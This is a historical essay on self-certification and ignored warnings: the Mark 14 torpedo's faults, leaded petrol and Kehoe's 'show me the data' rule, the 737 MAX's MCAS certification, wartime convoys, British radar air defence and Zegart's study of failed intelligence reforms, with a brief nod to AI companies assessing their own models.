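The Mark 14 was the main American submarine torpedo when the United States entered the Second World War. The Bureau of Ordnance's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, developed and built it, and also certified that it worked. Milford, who wrote a series of articles on American torpedoes, says that Newport had held a monopoly on developing and producing them since 1923. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, so the station tested them in ways that would not damage them.

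In the first weeks of the war, submarines defending the Philippine island of Luzon fired at least 96 Mark 14s in 45 attacks and sank three ships, according to Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*. Captains complained that torpedoes were passing under their targets. In late January 1942 the bureau sent a team to Pearl Harbor. Without testing the torpedo, the team blamed the crews' maintenance and training and the captains' lack of aggression. A submarine staff officer, who was not a neutral witness, later claimed that the team's leader had found no fault in the crews' procedures and had himself set a gyroscope backwards during the inspection.

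Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines in Western Australia, took the complaints seriously. On 20 June 1942 he had Skipjack fire at a fishing net hung in a bay near Albany. WW2DB reports that a torpedo set to run at 10 feet went through the net at 25. The bureau objected to his method, so he repeated the test in July, and three torpedoes set at 10 feet went through at 21. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, Pacific Fleet submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes by then. After Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened, Newport ran its own tests. On 1 August the bureau admitted that the torpedoes ran 10 feet deeper than set.

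The torpedo had two more faults, both in the exploder, which was meant to set off the warhead when it sensed a ship's magnetic field above it or when the torpedo struck the hull.

| Fault | Sign before the war | Bureau's admission | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran about 11 feet too deep | Newport's tests in October 1941 suggested 4 feet, but nobody told the submarine commands | 4 feet in March and April 1942, 10 feet on 1 August 1942 | Crews set it shallower from August 1942, and new parts followed |
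| Magnetic exploder fired too early or not at all | Unexplained early explosions at Newport in 1939 | Partial, with a redesign ordered in late 1942 | The Pacific Fleet switched it off in June 1943, and the last submarines did so by spring 1944 |
| Contact exploder jammed on square hits | Newport had to strengthen its spring in the late 1930s | Late summer 1943 | Modified firing pins from 30 September 1943 |

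The depth fault stayed hidden because Newport's depth recorder made almost the same error as the torpedo. The torpedo controlled its depth by sensing water pressure at its skin. Water flowing past a moving body changes the pressure on its surface by an amount proportional to the square of its speed. Near the tail, where the Mark 14's sensor sat, the flow lowered the pressure, so the control gear registered too shallow a depth and steered the torpedo below its set depth. Newport checked the depth with a recorder in the nose that also measured pressure. The flow lowered the pressure there by almost the same amount, so the recorder showed the torpedo running at its set depth.

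Checking the recorder in a tank of still water could not reveal the error, which appeared only when the torpedo was moving. The error grew quickly with speed, so a 46-knot torpedo had nearly twice the error of a 33-knot one. The warheads were also heavier than Newport's test heads, which made the torpedo run even deeper.

Firing through a net would have shown the true depth. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the bureau's official history of the war, says that Newport occasionally did this before the war, but that its staff discounted the net results when they differed from the recorder's. In a 1938 exercise off California, half of one destroyer command's torpedoes failed, and many came up with mud on their noses from water 90 feet deep, but the bureau's investigator was more impressed by signs of poor maintenance.

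The bureau had some reason to distrust the captains. According to the bureau's history, some captains hit with more than 60% of their shots and others with less than 10%, using the same weapon. As late as mid-1943, the submarine command at Pearl Harbor reported only nine contact exploder failures in more than 1,800 shots. Each fault also hid the next. The magnetic exploder had little chance of working when a torpedo ran far below a ship, and crews could not see how often the contact exploder failed until they relied on it alone. The bureau's doubts were reasonable, but they also justified a test, and the one Lockwood ran needed little more than a submarine and a fishing net.

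The last fault became obvious on 24 July 1943, when the submarine Tinosa crippled a large Japanese tanker and then hit it repeatedly without an explosion. Zimmerman (2013) counts eleven duds. Lockwood's men fired torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii and dropped dummy warheads onto a steel plate from 90 feet. The Naval Submarine League reports that seven of the ten exploders in the drop tests failed. When a fast torpedo struck squarely, it slowed so violently that the firing pin could not move properly, and a lighter pin solved the problem.

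Zimmerman quotes the historian Clay Blair, who concluded that submariners found and fixed every fault despite the bureau's stubborn opposition. Milford thinks such claims go too far, and the bureau did find the contact fault independently in Chesapeake Bay. *Torpedoes*, the bureau's own history, blames misplaced confidence and denies that the bureau wanted to hide mistakes. The bureau was judging itself, but the evidence mostly supports this account, since the Navy had nothing to gain from torpedoes that failed.

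Ralph Christie's conduct is the best evidence that judging one's own design made matters worse. He had helped develop the magnetic exploder in the 1920s, and in 1943 he commanded the submarines in the southwest Pacific. He kept the device in use there for months after Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered the Pacific Fleet to disable it. According to *Torpedoes*, Christie knew it worked badly but feared the Navy would abandon it for the rest of the war. The British had already given up their own magnetic exploder. German torpedoes had nearly the same three faults, and the German navy made many of the same excuses, though it then court-martialled four senior officers. The German parallel makes it difficult to blame the American failure on a few stubborn individuals.

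Admiral William Blandy, the head of the bureau, eventually rebuked his staff. He wrote that apparently nobody at the bureau or Newport had questioned the lack of tests, and he ordered that no torpedo device enter service until it had passed a test in conditions close to battle.

### Leaded petrol and Kehoe's rule

Lockwood could prove his case in an afternoon because a hole in a net has only one plausible cause. But lead from petrol harmed people slowly, and doctors could easily attribute the harm to something else.

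In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a form of uneven burning that wastes power. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation in 1924 to sell the compound. That October five workers died at Standard Oil's plant at Bayway, New Jersey, and dozens more fell ill, some with hallucinations. Workers making the compound in Ohio and at another New Jersey plant had also died. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 Ethyl suspended sales.

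The federal Bureau of Mines was already studying exhaust from leaded petrol, but General Motors was paying for the work. The historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz found that the bureau had agreed to submit its results to the company for approval before publishing them. Its first report, released just after the Bayway deaths, found no danger to the public.

The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a one-day conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, and Alice Hamilton, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, warned that cars would spread lead through the streets and that the harm would develop too gradually for people to notice. Robert Kehoe, a physician who advised Ethyl, replied that the company would give up the product if anyone showed that it was dangerous, but should not do so on the basis of opinions and fears. Historians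 now call this approach Kehoe's rule, or the "show me the data" paradigm.

Cumming appointed a committee of experts, who examined 252 men in Ohio, most of them drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 they reported that there were no good grounds for banning leaded petrol. But they warned that longer exposure or wider use might cause chronic disease, and they asked the government to continue the research. This was defensible as a provisional judgement, because better precautions had already made the factories safer and nobody could then measure the effects of small doses.

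The government did not continue the research, and for the next forty years most of it came from Kehoe, whose laboratory at the University of Cincinnati depended on money from Ethyl, General Motors and the chemical company DuPont. He argued that people had always absorbed some lead, that the body got rid of it, and that it did no harm below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. To show that lead in the body was natural, he tested villagers in rural Mexico who had little contact with cars. Critics later pointed out that the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery.

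Kehoe's rule is reasonable when someone independent is looking for the harm. A company cannot disprove every fear, and a society that banned every suspected product would lose many useful ones. But critics of leaded petrol could meet his demand only with research that almost nobody but the industry was funding. The rule also set no deadline after which a lack of studies would count against the product. In 1959 a Public Health Service committee let Ethyl raise the amount of lead in petrol, but expressed regret that the service had never done the studies recommended in 1926. The service had a written warning and the means to follow it up, so its inaction is a fairly clear case of institutional complacency.

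The challenge came from outside medicine, from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had dated the Earth by measuring traces of lead in meteorites. He had built an unusually clean laboratory for that work because lead from the air and equipment kept contaminating his samples. In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965), he estimated that Americans had about a hundred times as much lead in their blood as they would naturally. Kehoe had treated typical levels as natural. If Patterson was right, Kehoe's studies had no uncontaminated control group, because everyone he compared had already absorbed lead from human sources.

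Patterson had not shown that typical lead levels made people ill, so by Kehoe's rule he had not proved his case. A journal editor asked Kehoe to review the paper, and Kehoe recommended publishing it, largely because he expected other scientists to expose its errors. Patterson lost research funding soon afterwards. Later measurements supported his main point.

The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters on new cars. Ethyl sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could act on a significant risk without proof that people had been harmed. Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third, closely following the fall in the amount used in petrol. This was some of the best evidence yet that petrol had been a major source of the lead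 in people's blood, and researchers could collect it only because the government had acted before it had proof. In July 2021, 96 years after Cumming's conference, Algeria became the last country to end sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles.

### The 737 MAX and delegated oversight

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new, more efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines made it handle differently when the nose was high, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

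Boeing first intended MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let it act at low speed as well. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the redesigned system could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6, and could do so repeatedly. The original design had needed a second signal, from an instrument measuring the force of the manoeuvre, but the low-speed version did not.

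The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had long delegated part of its checking to the companies it regulated. It authorised certain Boeing employees to confirm on its behalf that designs met its rules. They knew the aircraft well, but Boeing paid them. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes several warnings that did not reach the regulator:

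- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four. Four of the authorised employees knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring more scrutiny and more pilot training. One of the authorised employees agreed.
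- In 2015 an authorised employee asked whether the failure of one sensor could mislead MCAS. In 2016 one raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation. Boeing kept the single sensor.

Within hours of the redesign's approval in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know that the system had become more powerful. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

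The report also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists after Boeing objected to their findings. Barkett and colleagues reasonably cite this as evidence of eroded oversight, but it does not explain how MCAS was approved. The example in the committee's summary concerns lightning protection on a different aircraft, the 787, and the similar dispute that the committee's leaders had raised earlier was over the MAX's rudder cables. The Transportation Department's Inspector General found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change to MCAS but key certification engineers did not, so those engineers could not object to it.

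Democratic staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* records that the committee's Republicans called it partisan. The report's language is often harsh, and its claim that industry had captured the FAA is an interpretation. But much of its account of MCAS comes from Boeing's emails and test records. It also acknowledges that Boeing did not have to share the 2012 test result, and that not all of the failures to inform the FAA broke the agency's rules. The failures that broke no rules are more worrying than breaches, because stricter enforcement alone would not have prevented them.

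On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA sent airlines instructions for pilots and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly.

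The FAA could still argue that a short delay was safe. The analysis assumed a fleet of about 4,800 aircraft flying for up to 45 years, so its estimate works out at one crash per 14,400 aircraft-years. At that rate, some 350 aircraft flying for six months would have had only about a 1% chance of another crash. But the estimate assumed that pilots would nearly always respond correctly, which Boeing's own test had given reason to doubt. The first crash had also come after only seventeen months of service, when airlines had about 200 of the aircraft. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the type three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. The FAA already knew how dangerous MCAS could be when it decided to keep the MAX flying after the first crash, so that decision is stronger evidence of complacency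 than its original approval of the aircraft.

### Whether outsiders can judge

Defenders of delegation argue that nobody outside the company knows enough to do the work. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told senators that ending the practice would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Barkett and colleagues see the same difficulty with AI companies that assess their own models, because people gain the necessary expertise mainly by building them.

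The torpedo and leaded petrol cases show that an outsider may need much less knowledge than the designer to judge a risk. Lockwood could measure a torpedo's depth without understanding how water flowed around it, and Patterson was not a doctor. In 1939 a physicist visiting Newport took about a week to find four causes of early explosions and to report that the engineers were not testing the exploder properly. But his visit achieved little, because the bureau left the corrections to the same engineers.

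The MAX supports the objection better. An FAA engineer could hardly have assessed the more powerful MCAS without knowing about it. That information had to originate with Boeing, although the FAA's flight-test staff could also have passed it on. A regulator therefore has to depend on the maker for some information, but it can still insist on being told of every change to a critical system, choose some of the tests itself and decide how much proof it needs. Secrecy does not always justify excluding outsiders either. Milford points out that the US Navy shared its secret radar research with the Army and Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1937, while Newport was still hiding its exploder from the fleet.

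In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. It also gave the agency a say in choosing the company employees who act on its behalf and banned companies from interfering with them.

### Accident investigation and confidential reporting

Aviation has two further safeguards against judges who depend on the technology. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American accidents. Since 1975 it has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. It does not certify aircraft, so it can criticise a certificate without admitting a mistake of its own. It lets manufacturers and airlines help gather facts because it needs their knowledge, but they do not take part in its final analysis. The board publishes its findings. It cannot order changes, but the Department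 of Transportation must reply to its recommendations within 90 days.

The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the country where it was designed takes part. While assisting the Indonesian and Ethiopian inquiries, the board made useful criticisms of Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react to MCAS, but only in September 2019, after 346 people had died. It recommended that the FAA have manufacturers allow for the confusion that several alarms at once can cause.

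Confidential reporting is meant to catch a danger earlier. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too soon and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA responded by paying for a national reporting system. NASA began running it in 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names before it shares a report, and the FAA generally does not penalise someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime.

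The MAX shows how much such a system depends on what pilots know. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, MCAS pushed down the nose of the same aircraft. A third pilot in the cockpit worked out that the crew could cut power to the stabiliser, which allowed them to land safely. The captain had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had taken it out of the manual. His entry in the maintenance log listed the warnings he had seen, but didn't mention that the crew had cut power to the stabiliser.

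American pilots reported concerns about the MAX to NASA in November 2018, after the first crash. In two of about five reports, pilots described the nose dropping while the autopilot was on, when MCAS does not operate, so the cause was probably something else. The others concerned the automatic throttle, the lack of information about MCAS, and the manual, which one captain considered badly inadequate. The FAA had access to these reports, but they attracted little public attention until journalists found them in NASA's database after the second crash.

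## From accepting a threat to acting on it: convoys and British air defence

An institution can believe a warning and still act too late. In early 1917 the Admiralty knew that German submarines might cost Britain the war, but it put off introducing convoys, an old and well-tried remedy, through three months of heavy losses. The Air Ministry knew in the mid-1930s that German bombers could reach London. It had no remedy when it began looking, but it found one and had it working when war broke out.

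### Convoys in 1917

Germany began sinking merchant ships without warning on 1 February 1917. Britain, its allies and neutral countries lost about 540,000 tons of shipping that month, 590,000 in March and 880,000 in April. About a quarter of the ocean-going ships that left Britain in April did not return. Admiral Jellicoe, the navy's professional head, told the American Rear Admiral William Sims that Britain could not continue the war if such losses went on.

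Jellicoe did not feel safe, so his delay was not complacency in the strict sense. He and his staff hesitated because they thought convoys, groups of merchant ships sailing together under escort, would fail. An Admiralty pamphlet of January 1917 advised against them wherever submarines might attack, because a large group seemed easier to hit and harder to defend. Officers doubted that merchant captains could keep formation at night, and captains the Admiralty consulted in February agreed. A convoy would also have to sail at the speed of its slowest ship and would crowd the port on arrival. The navy was short of destroyers, and many officers preferred to use them to hunt submarines.

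The objection about destroyers rested partly on a misleading number. The Admiralty published weekly figures of about 2,500 arrivals at British ports and as many departures, which was more ships than the navy could escort. But the figures included coasters and ferries, some counted several times a week. Commander Reginald Henderson, who organised escorts for ships carrying coal to France, learned from the Ministry of Shipping that only about 140 ocean-going ships arrived each week, or 20 a day. The inflated total also made the losses look bearable, since even April's sinkings came to only about 1% of 5,000 weekly movements.

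The belief that a convoy was an easy target was also wrong. If a submarine can see a ship ten miles away, a lone ship is visible along a lane 20 miles wide, and twenty lone ships make twenty such lanes. Twenty ships in a block two miles across make a single lane 22 miles wide, which cuts the expected number of sightings by about 95%. A submarine that did find a convoy seldom had time to hit more than one or two ships, and had to come within reach of the escorts to attack. The Admiralty already had evidence that convoys worked, because Henderson's coal ships had sailed in groups with only a light escort since February and had lost fewer than one in 200.

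David Lloyd George, the Prime Minister, later claimed to have forced the change by going to the Admiralty on 30 April. Sir Edward Carson, then First Lord, called this "the biggest lie ever told". Rear Admiral Alexander Duff, who ran the anti-submarine division, had recommended convoys on 26 April, and Jellicoe had approved them the next day. But Carson had his own reputation to protect, and the War Cabinet had agreed on the visit on 25 April, the day before Duff's recommendation. Historians now tend to give some of the credit to Lloyd George and some to Henderson and other junior officers who risked their careers to argue for convoys. They also attribute the change to the losses themselves and to America's entry into the war, which promised more destroyers.

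On 1 May the Admiralty told Washington that it had adopted a comprehensive convoy scheme "in principle", in a telegram that the Naval History and Heritage Command reproduces. Rear Admiral William S. Sims (1917) called it a trial in a cable home that day. The first convoy left Gibraltar on 10 May and arrived without loss, but the system took months to build. In August the Admiralty was only starting to form convoys for outward-bound ships, according to another telegram in the same collection.

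Sinkings of ships over 500 tons fell from 226 in April to 87 in September. Over the rest of the war, submarines sank well under 1% of the ships in ocean convoys, about a tenth of the rate for ships sailing alone. The gap was partly because submarines turned to easier targets, but that cannot explain why total losses also fell.

Jellicoe later argued that he had lacked the destroyers to begin convoys earlier. This is a fair defence of his failure to protect all shipping in February, but it does not explain why he waited until May for a trial that needed only a handful of warships.

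### The American coast in 1942

The US Navy had helped to escort the convoys of 1917 and 1918, and from 1940 Britain shared its lessons from the new war. On the night of 11 January 1942 the German submarine U-123 sank a British steamer off Nova Scotia. U-123 was the first of five submarines sent west, according to Legion Magazine's *An American Blunder*. The Naval Submarine League reports that submarines sank 13 ships in 16 days off the American east coast, and that tankers made up 70% of the tonnage lost. The Germans usually had only about six submarines on station. By the time the campaign ended in July, they had destroyed more than 200 merchant ships off the coast, according to HistoryNet.

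The Americans had few ships to stop the U-boats. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, lists seven Coast Guard cutters and a few old or unreliable patrol craft at the start. In March the Americans calculated that they needed 590 escorts and had 122, while the British needed 725 and had 383, according to *The Campaign in American Waters*, a chapter of the British official history. But the shortage does not explain why the coast stayed lit until April or May, which made ships visible against the glow of the towns.

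American commanders also wrongly concluded from the shortage of escorts that a weakly escorted convoy was worse than none, and they did not start regular coastal convoys until mid-May. British experience suggested the opposite, because much of the protection came from grouping ships and steering them away from known submarines, which required information more than escorts. According to NDU Press (2023), the publisher of the American National Defense University, military leaders blamed a lack of equipment for faults in their operations and organisation.

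Cohen and Gooch argued in *Military Misfortunes* that the Americans had copied British equipment and tactics but not the organisation that made them effective. In London, one room combined decoded signals, radio bearings and sightings into a picture of where submarines were, and passed it straight to the people who routed convoys. The Americans divided this work among several naval commands and the Army, whose bombers flew many of the patrols. Many writers have instead blamed Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, who disliked taking advice from the British. Cohen and Gooch rejected this explanation. King did not oppose convoys in principle, and in June 1942 he wrote that escort was the only method that gave any promise of success.

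Rodger Winn, who ran the British tracking room, went to Washington that spring to urge the Navy to set up its own. An American admiral reportedly told him that the Navy wanted to learn its own lessons and had plenty of ships to learn them with. Winn lost his temper, but he persuaded the admiral. A year later, in May 1943, King put anti-submarine intelligence, research and convoy routing under a single headquarters, the Tenth Fleet. Cohen and Gooch point out that the US Navy sank 36 submarines in the eighteen months before this change and 75 in the six months after.

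These figures probably exaggerate the effect of reorganisation, since the Navy also gained many more escorts, aircraft and decoded messages in 1943. King still bears some of the blame, because he had the authority to create the Tenth Fleet but took about seventeen months of war to do so.

Cohen and Gooch used the case as their example of a failure to learn, in which an organisation ignores readily available lessons. They also described a failure to anticipate, which means not preparing for a foreseeable danger, as in Israel in 1973. A failure to adapt means not responding to events as they unfold, as in the British landing at Gallipoli in 1915. They called a failure catastrophic when all three occurred together, as they thought had happened in France in 1940.

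In a critical review that shares the book's title, *Military Misfortunes*, Doughty compared choosing among these categories to a pathologist choosing between poor health, accident and suicide as the cause of death. He also objected that the method depends on first naming the failure, which historians usually disagree about. His criticism is fair, but it applies more to labels such as "failure to learn" than to the account of 1942, which attributes the failure to the division of information among several commands, a specific cause that historians can check.

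### Radar and the Dowding system

*The Strategy of the Boffins* (Cortes, 2026) reports that fighters intercepted only two of every five attacking aircraft in the Royal Air Force's 1934 exercises. That November, a government committee estimated that fighters needed sixteen minutes' warning of bombers flying at 250 miles an hour. This meant detecting them nearly 70 miles away, far beyond the reach of human observers. A. P. Rowe, an Air Ministry scientist, read the ministry's files on air defence that year and warned that Britain would probably lose a war within the next ten years unless science found a new method.

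In January 1935 the Air Ministry set up a small committee under the chemist Henry Tizard to look for a defence against bombers. The ministry also asked Robert Watson-Watt, a radio engineer, whether a "death ray" could disable bombers or their crews. His colleague Arnold Wilkins calculated that it could not, but he remembered a Post Office report that passing aircraft disturbed radio signals, and suggested using radio to detect bombers instead.

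The committee wanted £10,000 for research, but Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, who was in charge of research and development, would not release it until he had evidence that the idea worked. Bournemouth University's *The Daventry Demonstration* describes the test on 26 February 1935, when a Heyford bomber flew near a BBC transmitter at Daventry that put out a continuous 10-kilowatt beam. If the aircraft reflected the beam, its echo would interfere with the signal arriving directly from the transmitter. The observers saw what Wilkins called a "rhythmic beating" on their screen and could follow the bomber for about eight miles, according to IET Archives' *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015).

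The test's eight-mile range was too short for defence, but it showed that an aircraft reflected enough radio energy to detect. The test used an existing transmitter and took place within weeks of the committee's first meeting. Watson-Watt's team was at work on the Suffolk coast by 13 May and could detect aircraft 40 miles away by July. In December the government approved £60,000 for the first five stations. Penley's *Early Radar History* dates the first to August 1936. By September 1939 twenty stations could reliably detect aircraft 60 to 70 miles away, close to the distance that the 1934 estimate required. Watson-Watt got them built quickly by accepting equipment that was good enough, a policy he called "the cult of the imperfect".

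Once bombers were detected, fighters still had to reach them. At Tizard's urging, the air force began rehearsing interceptions at Biggin Hill, an airfield south of London, in 1936, before most of the stations existed. Controllers on the ground had to direct fighters to a moving target using positions that were already slightly out of date. Tizard gave them a simple rule. The controller drew a line from the fighters to the bombers, measured the angle between that line and the bombers' course, and sent the fighters in at the same angle from their end of the line. The two courses and the line formed an isosceles triangle, so fighters flying as fast as the bombers would meet them where the courses crossed, and faster ones would arrive early. If the bombers turned, he drew a new triangle. Cortes reports that by the end of the year the air force was confident of intercepting 90% of daylight raids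 that kept to a constant height.

Dowding took over the new Fighter Command in 1936 and built a system around these methods. Radar stations telephoned their reports to his headquarters, where staff compared them and removed duplicates and errors. Because the radar faced out to sea, volunteers of the Observer Corps tracked raids that had crossed the coast. Headquarters passed the combined picture to regional groups, which chose the squadrons to send up, and to local sector controllers, who guided the pilots by radio. In the Battle of Britain, from July to October 1940, Germany lost nearly 2,000 aircraft and Britain about 1,500, and Germany gave up its attempt to win control of the air.

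Alexander's *'Despised and Neglected'?* traces the design of Britain's air defence system to 1917, when Major General Edward Ashmore linked observers, guns, searchlights and fighters around London by telephone under one commander. The air force kept the plan after the war and practised it regularly, and in 1931 its fighters intercepted 83% of daylight raids in exercises. Faster bombers then cut the warning time. Radar restored it for an existing organisation whose officers already knew how to use it, which makes Alexander's account more convincing than those that suggest the system began in 1935. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World's First Integrated Air Defense System*, for example, claims that the air force took nearly two decades to create an organisation responsible for improving air defence, but the article itself mentions a command formed for that purpose in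 1925.

### Why air defence moved faster

The three cases differ in who controlled the remedy, how quickly people tested it, whether they could obtain it, and whether they practised using it.

| | Convoys, 1917 | American coast, 1942 | British air defence, 1935–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner with authority | Jellicoe, who doubted the remedy | King, with the work divided among several commands | Dowding, in charge of research and then of the fighters |
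| Quick, decisive test | Coal convoys from February, whose results the staff discounted | British experience, which commanders discounted | Daventry, within weeks |
| Remedy within reach | Yes, for a trial | Partly, with few escorts | Yes, after about four years of building |
| Rehearsal | None before the first convoys | Little | Biggin Hill from 1936 |

The tests differed more in how the people in charge received them than in quality. The coal convoys were better evidence for convoys than an eight-mile echo was for radar. But nobody at the Admiralty had said how few losses would justify ocean convoys. Dowding had said beforehand what result would release the money, and that agreed threshold made the result much harder to explain away.

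Authority mattered again in 1936, when the Air Ministry dissolved the Tizard Committee and re-formed it without the physicist Frederick Lindemann, an ally of Winston Churchill. Lindemann had used his seat to press for infrared detection and aerial mines, and other members had resigned in protest. After he was removed, work on radar continued. Had radar failed, people might now say the ministry had silenced a dissenter. A better defence of the decision than radar's success is that the committee had examined both of Lindemann's ideas and judged that neither would be ready in time.

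Comparing one success with two slow responses cannot prove that these conditions caused the difference, but two other comparisons support that explanation. Germany had excellent radar sets by 1939 but no comparable system for directing fighters, so radar alone does not explain the British advantage. Britain also responded badly to the submarine threat in the same years. The Admiralty did not begin to increase its anti-submarine forces substantially until 1939, and *Neither Navy Was Ready* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1981) calls this the Admiralty's greatest error. Many naval officers trusted sonar to deal with submarines, although they had rarely tested it in conditions like those of the wartime Atlantic.

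Fear also helped air defence, which was ready in time partly because the government overestimated the danger. British leaders expected an immediate knockout blow from the air, but the German air force had built its bombers mainly to support the army and had to improvise its attack on Britain in 1940. However, Alexander argues that Britain's defensive strategy contributed to the fall of France.

### Zegart's count of failed reforms

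American intelligence agencies in the 1990s had many warnings and proposed remedies but nobody with the power to carry them out. Zegart (2007), in *Spying Blind*, examined twelve unclassified studies of intelligence and counterterrorism published between 1991 and 2001. They made 514 recommendations, of which 340 concerned the intelligence agencies. She then traced what had happened to each of the 340 before the attacks of 11 September 2001:

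| Result | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully carried out | 35 | 10% |
| Partly carried out | 30 | 9% |
| Carried out to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |
| No action | 268 | 79% |

Several of the 35 successes merely called for further study. The largest common theme, with 94 recommendations, was poor coordination.

The count avoids one kind of hindsight, because the studies made their recommendations before the attacks. But it gives minor and major changes the same weight, and Zegart acknowledges that governments sometimes appoint commissions to deflect blame or delay action. The count is strong evidence that the agencies failed to act on advice, but much weaker evidence that the advice would have stopped the attacks. The political scientists Joshua Rovner and Austin Long challenged Zegart's argument in *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (2006), an exchange with her.

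Zegart gives three reasons for the inaction. Organisations resist changing their own routines and cultures. Presidents, legislators and officials gain little from reform and may lose power through it. The fragmented American system of government also gives opponents many chances to block new laws. In December 1998 George Tenet, the head of central intelligence, declared that his agencies were at war with Osama bin Laden and should spare no resources. But Tenet controlled only a small part of the intelligence budget, and on the day of the attacks his Counterterrorist Center had five analysts assigned to bin Laden. The FBI had also made terrorism its top priority in 1998, but three years later only 6% of its staff worked on it.

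She thinks leaders matter less than most people think. Officials in the Clinton administration credited their daily meetings with preventing attacks around New Year 2000. But the main success came when Diana Dean, a customs inspector, noticed a nervous driver leaving a ferry in Washington state. He was carrying explosives meant for Los Angeles airport. Dean had received no special alert, and she credited her training and experience. This is good evidence that the meetings didn't lead to the arrest, but a single arrest cannot show that they achieved nothing. Information from the case led officials to suspected terrorists in several cities, and senior attention may have helped them follow it up.

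Zegart's account of Robert Mueller, who became director of the FBI a week before the September 11 attacks, is a stronger argument. He had authority, political support and a disaster to justify urgency, and he made new computers a priority. But in February 2005 he told Congress that an electronic filing system had cost $170 million and did not work. The bureau had never learned to manage large technical projects. Dowding, by contrast, had Watson-Watt's engineers to build the equipment and an air force that had practised interception for years. Giving a decision an owner with authority is therefore not enough if the organisation lacks the skills to carry it out.

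### Posen and Rosen on who changes armed forces

Two American political scientists disagree about where such authority comes from. Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed forces rarely change themselves, so civilian leaders have to intervene when the threat from abroad grows. In his account, these leaders rely on mavericks inside the service because they lack military expertise. Stephen Rosen disputed this in *Winning the Next War* (1991). According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2025), he found that major change happens when senior officers redefine how their service will fight and create paths to promotion for younger officers who share the new idea.

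Both used British air defence as evidence. Posen's best example is the defence review of 1937, in which the minister Sir Thomas Inskip gave fighters priority over bombers against the air force's wishes, partly because fighters were cheaper and quicker to build. But Posen also held that almost nothing useful had been done before 1934, which the exercises of the 1920s contradict. Dowding was not much of a maverick either, since in 1935 he was one of the most senior officers in the service and controlled its research budget.

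Alexander takes Rosen's side. He cites meetings in July 1923 at which Hugh Trenchard, the head of the air force and a firm believer in bombing, proposed 13 fighter squadrons out of 52. His senior officers argued for more, and he settled on 17. Yet in Alexander's own account, civilians prompted most of the large steps. Ministers ordered the reorganisation of London's defences in 1917 and the expansion of 1923. They mostly decided how much air defence Britain would have, and officers worked out how to make it effective.

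The convoy decision fits Posen's account better, since Lloyd George supplied the pressure and Henderson the expertise. The Navy created the Tenth Fleet mainly on its own initiative. Rosen's emphasis on promotion is most persuasive for the American agencies. Zegart found that they rewarded officials for staying within their own organisations, so an officer who worked across them, as the commissions recommended, did his career some harm. However, changing who gets promoted takes years to have an effect. A young officer who learned air defence in the early 1920s might command a group by 1940, but Jellicoe had only a few months before the losses became unbearable.

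## How far the precedents can be trusted

Most of the cases described so far became well known because they ended in disaster. Historians seldom write about warnings that an institution was right to ignore, so these cases alone cannot show that an ignored warning is a sign of trouble.

### What a sample of disasters leaves out

Suppose institutions receive 100 warnings of disaster, of which 10 are true, and ignore 90% of the true warnings and 90% of the false ones.

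| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Heeded | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

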